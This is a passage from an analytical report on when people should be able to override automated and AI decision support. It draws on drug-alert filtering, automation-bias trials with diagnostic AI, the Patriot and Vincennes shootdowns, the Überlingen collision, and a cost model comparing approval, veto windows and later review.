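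The danger is that a filter trained on past overrides will lower the override rate almost regardless of whether it hides the right alerts. It learns to predict what doctors do, including their mistakes. In the Boston intensive care units, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts and 96.8% of dose alerts. Reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate, but only 43.9% of the dose overrides. Because doctors overrode both types at almost the same rate, the filter could hide both. The dose sample was small, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figure. The filter will be most likely to hide the alerts that doctors override most consistently, whether or not they are right to override them.

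An override doesn't prove that the doctor ignored the alert. In one study that Hussain and colleagues reviewed, patients' charts showed that doctors followed alerts far more often than their clicks indicated. A doctor might dismiss an alert but still check the patient's heart rhythm, and may stop checking if a filter hides the alert.

Asking clinicians to label bad alerts helps less than one would hope. Rehr and colleagues studied a system that let clinicians give "Inaccurate warning" as the reason for an override. Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode an alert ever used the label, and it accounted for 268 of 26,501 overrides, about 1%. The researchers reviewed 93 of these overrides and judged 66% appropriate. Of the overrides of allergy alerts, 40 of 48 were appropriate, but none of the overrides of interaction alerts were. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records behind those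 alerts during the patient's stay, so the rest could set off the same false alarm again.

A safer filter would be trained on cases that reviewers have judged, and an override would prompt an investigation of the alert before it was removed. Many of the worst alerts can be removed without machine learning. For example, the Boston researchers suggested dropping kidney alerts for one-off doses of electrolytes when a recent blood test is in a safe range. A pharmacist can read and challenge a rule like that much more easily than a model's probability score.

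Whatever method a hospital uses to filter alerts, it has to keep checking the ones it hides. Doctors can't respond to alerts they don't see, so the hospital can't tell from the log whether the filter was wrong or whether a new group of patients has made a warning useful again. It can record the hidden alerts and have a pharmacist review a random sample, with more attention to the dangerous ones. The hospital shouldn't count on doctors to notice when a warning is missing. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed far more prescribing errors when the software was running but gave no alert than when they had no software.

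Experts have suggested that doctors should accept at least 60% of alerts, a figure that Rehr and colleagues say rests on opinion. A hospital could meet that target simply by hiding the alerts its doctors tend to reject. The hospital would then in effect be overriding those alerts in advance, for every doctor and every patient. If a hidden alert would have prevented a death, the doctor who never saw it should not be blamed.

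## Whether doctors notice when diagnostic AI is wrong

Doctors can easily recognise many bad drug alerts, such as a warning about a blood thinner that the patient no longer takes. A wrong AI diagnosis is harder to spot because, as Sánchez suggests in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), checking a diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one from scratch.

Researchers test whether doctors notice AI errors by mixing wrong advice with correct advice and recording who follows it. This gives a fairly direct estimate of *c*, the share of wrong outputs that people catch and correct. Nearly all of these experiments use old scans or vignettes (written descriptions of a patient), so the doctors know that their mistakes won't hurt anyone.

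### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

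Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. Since half of the second group's cases contained no planted errors, the loss on the affected cases was probably about twice the difference between these averages. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes a scoring rubric designed to detect uncritical acceptance. This could exaggerate the gap in reasoning scores, but it wouldn't explain why first-choice diagnoses also got worse.

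Qazi and colleagues attribute the 14-point gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. A physician who spotted all three planted errors would still have had to solve those cases alone, while physicians in the other group had correct advice. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. All the physicians had also taken the course, so, as Sánchez notes, the trial shows that the course didn't make them immune, but not whether it helped.

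In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question without help, then saw the response of CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Having each physician's unaided answer let the researchers separate CORA's benefit from its harm.

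In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35%). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

These physicians did look at the evidence, and it seems to have misled some of them. Nobody varied the sources at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the result is a problem for the US rule that exempts some software from FDA review partly because a doctor can check the basis for its advice, since a doctor can check it and still reach the wrong answer.

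### Earlier experiments with scans

Before 2025, most of the evidence came from studies of AI that reads medical images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought an AI system had suggested a grade for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

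When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also found that experience helped. Its nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans normal without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal both times.

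The mammogram figures exaggerate what would happen in a clinic, where real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. The radiologists also never read the scans without suggestions, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult to read anyway.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 93 of those 120 (78%), the pathologist's diagnosis with AI matched the wrong output. That rate alone could overstate automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 cases the pathologist was also wrong without AI. The AI's error replaced a correct diagnosis in only 12 cases.

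People and software often fail on the same difficult cases. These errors need a different remedy from those caused by trusting the software too much. Telling pathologists to trust it less would not help in the 81 cases where they had no better answer of their own.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. At these rates, clinicians would be better off without AI if more than about a fifth of the predictions they saw came from the biased model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation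 with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

Doctors also miss problems when the software fails to flag them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusual number of AI errors, but Lyell and colleagues found the same pattern among students prescribing drugs.

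### Rejecting advice that was right

Doctors don't accept everything diagnostic software tells them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to work through difficult vignettes with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done far better if they had copied a good GPT-4 answer each time.

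The trial didn't establish why the doctors fell short. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or written poor prompts and never seen the correct suggestions. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

Chanda and colleagues' counts are more informative, because every physician saw CORA's answer. In 171 decisions, the physician started out wrong and CORA was right. Physicians rejected CORA's right answer in 61 of these and remained wrong. By comparison, they abandoned a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong.

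Their published counts are also enough to work out all four outcomes:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions. Seeing its answer raised the physicians' accuracy substantially, from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they would have done better still by copying it every time. In the earlier formula, *q* was 10.4% and *c* was 33.7%. With CORA's accuracy and such a low *c*, overrides help only if *q* is below about 4.8%.

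In all 31 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician had started with the right answer and kept it. In the other 44 cases where CORA was wrong, the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and none found the right one after seeing CORA's. In six of the 67 cases in the top row, the physician started with the right answer and saw that CORA agreed, but still changed it, which is hard to explain.

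These were multiple-choice questions, so the physicians couldn't examine the patient or ask about anything the text left out, and they lacked the local knowledge that best justifies an override. But CORA used Llama-4 Scout, which is far from the strongest model available. A more accurate model would leave even less room for mistaken overrides.

### Why radiologists don't gain more

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how professional radiologists combine an AI prediction with their own reading. The AI predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did. A version dated August 2026 reports the same results.

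One study found that radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight and treat it as independent of their own reading. Suppose pneumonia is as likely as not before anyone looks at an X-ray. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds at 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction is also 3 to 1. If the two readings were independent, the combined odds would be 9 to 1. But if both depend on the same shadow, the second adds almost nothing and the odds should stay close to 3 to 1.

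A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight can therefore be slow to change their mind when it disagrees. The same radiologist can be too confident when it agrees, because they count the shadow twice.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. The radiologists' years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI helped them.

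This seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment, where experienced radiologists did better against wrong suggestions. Experienced radiologists may resist all advice more, which helps their accuracy when the AI is wrong and hurts it when the AI is right. An experiment that tests only wrong advice would show only the benefit. Whatever the explanation, a hospital that gave override rights only to its senior radiologists would have little reason to expect better results. Experience didn't reliably predict which bail judges did better either.

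### When the pair does worse than its better half

A doctor using AI can outperform the doctor alone but still do worse than the AI alone, as happened with CORA. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023, for this pattern. A later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that on average, people working with AI did not outperform the better of the person alone or the AI alone.

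If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the doctor and AI together outperform the AI alone only when the doctor's overrides fix more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as the AI improves. If the doctor is more accurate, working with the AI improves on the doctor's accuracy only when the AI changes the doctor's mind mostly in cases where the doctor was wrong. Either way, the doctor has to judge which of them is right in each case, and knowing which is more accurate on average isn't enough to do that.

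Later reviews are a little more encouraging about how doctors with AI compare with doctors alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians using language models outperformed unaided clinicians on average for several diagnostic outcomes, although the benefit varied in size and many studies had a risk of bias. It also describes a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either that trial or a 2026 diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues.

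The results for images are weaker. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists.

When a hospital won't let AI diagnose anyone alone, the comparison that matters to its patients is between doctors who use AI and doctors who don't. But if the hospital justifies keeping doctors by claiming that they catch the AI's errors, it should also compare doctors who use AI with the AI alone.

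### What happens with real patients

Trials in clinical practice have had better results than many of the vignette studies would suggest. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomised 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0, with no more false alarms in the AI group. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths called adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without.

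Sánchez suggests that AI may help more with these tasks because the software marks a spot that the doctor can check by looking. A written diagnosis is harder to check. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it directly. These trials also don't show how often doctors rejected false marks, since they measured the combined result of doctor and software.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians in real consultations blindly copied from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had PreA's help from notes by those who did not, which suggests that the physicians weren't pasting in its assessments. But the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot entirely, and since nobody planted errors, the trial can't show whether they would have caught any.

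Doctors may also get worse at finding problems on their own after they start using AI. In four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, it would undermine the case for giving doctors the final say, because a doctor who is losing the skill to find adenomas is also less likely to notice when the software misses one.

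### Judging first

The most intuitive remedy is to make doctors commit to a written answer before they see the AI's. They then can't anchor on its output, and any disagreement is obvious. The written answer might also help a doctor in front of a jury.

There is little evidence that having physicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer improves accuracy. *AI Consilium* reports that Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion, and that both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but this doesn't establish that either order is better. All of the physicians who used CORA judged first, and when they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their answer 35% of the time. Without a group that saw CORA's answer first, we can't tell whether judging first lowered that figure.

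Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's answer also can't help when both make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study of pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error. Time pressure weakened this effect.

### Displayed confidence and explanations

Physicians in one study scored higher when they were warned which AI outputs to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than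 the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The ratings came from three language models from different families, so the physicians may have been following a second automated output instead of thinking harder. This is fine if the ratings are right. But the researchers planted the errors, and other models would probably spot those more easily than natural mistakes they might make themselves. The physicians also received both parts of the warning together, so the trial can't show which part worked.

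Explanations did not clearly help clinicians notice AI errors in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which half of the clinicians saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas behind each prediction. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmap could highlight low bone density, which should have been a clue that the model was using age. The biased predictions still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with heatmaps and 11.3 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

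*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. CORA's citations are also a kind of explanation, and they were associated with better decisions when CORA was right and worse ones when it was wrong.

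### Training and feedback

Qazi's 20-hour course evidently wasn't enough, though physicians without it might have done worse. Telling people afterwards whether they were right may work better than a course. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that, in studies that gave participants this feedback, AI explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone. In studies without feedback, explanations were associated with worse results. The studies also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

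Feedback would at least address a real weakness, since a radiologist who wrongly overrides the AI and sends a patient home may not learn of the cancer for years, if ever. Angelova and colleagues proposed similar feedback for bail judges.

### Giving some cases to one reader

Agarwal and colleagues go further and conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their two mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using AI. Radiologists should presumably get the cases where knowledge of the patient matters most, and the AI those where it is reliably more accurate.

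For at least one narrow task, screening people with diabetes for eye disease, software already works without a specialist checking the result. In a trial of 900 people that Sánchez describes, the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. In MASAI, radiologists still read mammograms, but their reading workload fell by 44%, so many mammograms must have had one human reading where the standard method would have required two.

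Routing some cases to the AI alone still requires judgment, because someone has to decide which cases it handles and check whether it is still accurate on them. No doctor sees these cases, so no doctor can override the output, and no one can pretend that a doctor will catch the software's mistakes. There is therefore a strong argument that the hospital that chose the routing rule should answer for them.

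## Overrides with seconds to decide: air defence and collision avoidance

An air defence crew may have only a minute or two before a missile lands, and the pilots of two airliners on a collision course may have even less. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading can look at the scan again, but in air defence and collision avoidance, the delay from checking an output can kill people. A check is therefore worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

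### When a check is worth the delay

Suppose software recommends an action, such as firing at an object on the radar. The recommendation is wrong with probability *e*, and acting on a wrong recommendation does harm *H*. If a reviewer catches a wrong recommendation with probability *p*, review prevents an average of *e·p·H* of harm per case.

Against this, every case has to wait for the reviewer, which costs *D*. The reviewer also wrongly stops right actions with probability *q*, and each of those mistakes costs *M*. A share 1 − *e* of the recommendations are right, so review pays if

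*e·p·H* > *D* + (1 − *e*)·*q·M*

Without *D*, this condition is the same as the earlier one for overrides to reduce harm, except that *e* replaces 1 − *a*, *p* replaces *c* and *H*/*M* replaces *k*.

Suppose *e* = 0.02, *p* = 0.5, *H* = 100, *q* = 0.01 and *M* = 50, with harm measured in any unit. The check prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit of harm per case, while wrongful stops cause 0.98 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.49. Review therefore reduces total harm only if the delay causes less than 0.51 units. The crew should review if waiting would cause 0.2 units, but act at once if it would cause 0.6.

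Whether higher stakes strengthen the case for a human check depends on which mistake becomes more harmful. If *H* rises tenfold because the object might be a full airliner, the check prevents 10 units of harm and is well worth making even when waiting adds 0.6. If *M* rises tenfold instead, because the object might be a missile with a chemical warhead, wrongful stops alone add 4.9 units of harm, and review does net harm even if it takes no time. If *H*, *M* and *D* all rise tenfold, whether the check is worth making does not change.

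Time pressure also lowers *p*. A crew with five seconds might catch only one wrong recommendation in 20. That would prevent 0.1 units of harm, while wrongful stops would still cause 0.49, so a rushed check can be worse than none. When staff prepare a target list over hours or days, *D* is close to zero and they have time to raise *p*, so this argument against checking mostly no longer applies. Sepsis alerts fall in between, since a nurse usually has time to examine the patient but not to wait until morning.

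### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 invasion of Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage.

Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Register (2004) reports that one was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March and the other a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier on 2 April. The software had classified one as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

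The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles helps explain these errors. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so roughly 30% of its targets would be wrong. In a heavy attack with 200 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same software would be wrong about one target in 2,000. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war.

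The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, which fits two friendly aircraft and nine missiles. With 18% for *e* and the example's other values, review is worthwhile until the loss from waiting reaches about 8.6 units, compared with 0.51 before. The 18% figure is rough because it rests on two incidents, and it leaves out any false targets that crews rejected. Still, it suggests a human check was worth considerable delay in this war.

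Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that in some of the incidents Patriot was in a mode that needed a person to approve each engagement. The human check failed in those cases because someone confirmed the wrong target.

It's hard to see how the crews could have done much better. The Army had trained operators to trust the software. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that for 12 years it had trained the responsible officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined. The electronic system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed very badly. Communications were poor enough that a battery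 could be "very much alone", as the Defense Science Board put it. According to The Register, British investigators thought the crew that shot down the Tornado was inexperienced and lacked equipment that could have helped identify the aircraft. In the formula, *p* was tiny because the crews had little to check the classification against.

Most of these problems were outside the crews' control, which supports the view that institutions should answer for the outcome. The identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled by the lack of will to fix it. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames accidents like these partly on poor contact between soldiers and software contractors. It describes another Patriot failure, in which the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a patch but didn't prioritise it,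 because they doubted that anyone would leave the computer on for so long. Poor contact could plausibly have contributed to the 2003 shootdowns too, although the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. These additions matter at least as much as the control itself. If the Army had given the same crews only more control, they would probably have approved the same targets a few seconds later.

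### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The airliner flew towards the ship, which shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, displays and missile control, had tracked the plane accurately throughout.

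The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes to reconstruct how the plane was misidentified. Aircraft answer radio queries with identifying codes. An operator queried the plane as it left the airfield, but his equipment stayed trained on the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he reported an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system itself recorded a code for the plane that any aircraft, civilian or military, can send.

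Soon afterwards, an officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the plane remained labelled an F-14. It climbed throughout its flight, but shortly before Rogers fired, a sailor reported that it was descending, as if to attack. The investigators thought the sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

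Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. In an endorsement attached to the US Department of Defense report, General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had permission to fire when the plane was 20 miles away, but to be careful he waited until it was about 10 miles away. The plane took roughly a minute and a half to cover that distance. The extra time didn't help because he spent most of it on the gunboats, and the reports he received about the plane were wrong.

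A glance at a console would have been much quicker and helped more. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed on the reports of a descent without looking at his own console, which Crist wrote would have immediately shown the plane climbing. Looking would have taken a second or two and would very likely have exposed the mistake, so it was almost certainly worth the delay, even with a suspected fighter nine miles away.

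The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, since even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. They may be right, but they had no way to test this.

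The Vincennes crew misread correct data from Aegis, and nobody seems to have realised that they were contradicting the system. The case is sometimes treated as one of people rejecting a correct machine, and Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the plane as civilian. The official report does not support this. It states that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgment, so the crew had no verdict to override.

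The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was under less pressure and read the situation better. Its captain judged that the plane was not a threat, and some of his crew thought it was a civilian flight. Their job was easier because the plane wasn't heading for their ship, but their judgment suggests that the data were readable and that stress caused much of the error.

The investigators recommended no discipline, and the defence secretary withdrew the one censure that Crist had issued. The investigators did recommend equipment changes, such as showing altitude on the captain's large screen and making the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft. The US military was investigating itself, so we should be wary of how easily it cleared its own people. The design changes were still sensible, because they would make a quick check easier for the next crew.

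### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were flying at about 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that first warns pilots about nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, issues a "resolution advisory", which is an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

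The timeline below comes from the German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins descending; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which the crew soon begins |
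| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed that the two instructions conflicted. Three seconds after the first advisory, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had given his instruction before the advisory, and he repeated it while they were discussing what to do.

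The crew had one clue that the controller's information was unreliable. He told them the other plane was to their right, but the copilot could tell it was to their left. Still, a crew can't be expected to work out in half a minute whether the controller or TCAS is more trustworthy, especially when the rules didn't settle which to follow. BFU found the international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The Swiss air traffic company had also tolerated for years having one controller work alone on quiet nights while a colleague rested.

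Überlingen also shows why it can be dangerous to override a system that coordinates people. Each crew's safe choice depended on what the other crew did, and neither had time to ask. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, which took them into the path of the Tupolev. If they had stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev had descended just as it did, the planes would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. By contrast, a doctor who wrongly rejects a drug alert doesn't usually make a colleague's correct decision fatal.

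### Obey first, explain later

After the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flight standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller tells them to do something else. The exception is when following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by stalling it or flying it into a hillside. Pilots must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. They tell the controller about it as soon as their workload allows. The controller then stops trying to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

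The rule fits the delay condition well. *D* is very large because seconds decide whether the planes collide, and *M* includes the risk that the other crew's obedience makes a collision more likely. *p* is low because pilots at night can rarely judge another plane's height and path better than the instruments can. The rule still allows an override for a broken leg, such as a mountain that the pilot can see and TCAS has not accounted for.

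This is the clearest support so far for limiting overrides, but it doesn't apply to all decision support. TCAS does one narrow task with good sensors, and everyone involved wants the same outcome, none of which is true of a bail algorithm. Even in aviation, crews don't always follow a clear rule. In a later near miss, Swiss investigators found that one crew followed its advisory at first but then went back to obeying the controller.

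US law also gives pilots broad authority. Section 91.3 of the Federal Aviation Regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, with the final say over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as needed to deal with it. The Federal Aviation Administration can then ask for a written report. Under a separate rule, pilots who depart from a controller's clearance in an emergency or in response to a resolution advisory must tell the controller as soon as possible.

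The emergency rule lets a pilot override the rules and explain afterwards, whereas the Philadelphia pop-up made doctors justify themselves before they could prescribe. When seconds matter, explaining afterwards is clearly better, because writing an explanation first adds to *D* without making the decision any safer. But if nobody read the reports, pilots would have the authority without the accountability that is supposed to come with it.

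### What training and doctrine change

Patriot and Aegis allow a rare comparison between two organisations that use similar automation differently. Kahn and colleagues find that the two systems' modes match closely. In both, operators can identify targets themselves, let the software identify them, or let it pick targets for a person to engage. Both also have an automatic mode that fires at threats within set limits unless a person stops it.

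Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, on the grounds that crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said that the Army's training relied on "rote drills" instead of judgment. After Patriot's reputed success in the 1991 Gulf War, operators had also grown used to reacting fast and trusting what they saw on the screen.

The Navy relied more on people. Several sailors work on identifying each aircraft, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty, but also says that if time is short and the right response doesn't arrive, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy. Crews were therefore taught to distrust the equipment, but also to be ready to shoot when they were unsure. Distrusting a machine makes people safer only if what the crew does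 instead is safer than accepting the machine's answer.

Training mostly changes *p* and *q* in the formula, because it determines whether a crew can recognise a wrong classification and how often it rejects a correct one. Doctrine determines whether the system waits for the crew, and so how much delay a check adds. Neither can be inferred from the equipment's specification, because an army can buy a system with a human in the loop and then train that person to approve everything.

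The comparison doesn't show which service had the better approach. It rests on one Navy accident and a few Army incidents 15 years later in a very different war, and it doesn't count how many targets each service handled correctly. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it's only indirect evidence of how that crew was trained. Kahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that either approach can end in disaster, but the comparison doesn't show how often each one does, which a commander choosing between them would want to know.

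### Approval, a veto window or later review

Designers of fast systems can require a human to approve each action (human in the loop), give a human a short window to veto it (human on the loop), or let the system act and have people review the result afterwards.

Approval gives the reviewer the best chance of catching an error but delays the action for as long as the review takes. A veto window can add almost no delay if it runs while the system is doing something it has to do anyway, such as preparing to fire, but the person watching will probably catch less because nothing forces them to look. Later review adds no delay and can't save anyone in the present case, though it can reduce *e* for the next one.

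The table shows how much net harm each rule prevents per case in the first example, compared with acting at once. The figures are for a hypothetical person with a veto who catches only 20% of wrong actions, wrongly stops 0.5% of right ones and adds no delay.

| Rule | If nobody responds | Waiting for approval costs 0.2 | Waiting for approval costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | System does nothing | 0.31 | −0.09 |
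| Veto window | System acts | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Action with later review | System acts | 0 | 0 |

Requiring a person's approval before the system acts works better than giving them a veto when delay does little harm, but worse when delay does a lot. The veto's advantage also depends on how well people use it. If they catch only 10% of the system's wrong actions, the harm from wrongful stops slightly outweighs the benefit of those catches. An organisation that relies on a veto should therefore run realistic drills that include wrong targets and measure how often people use the veto correctly.

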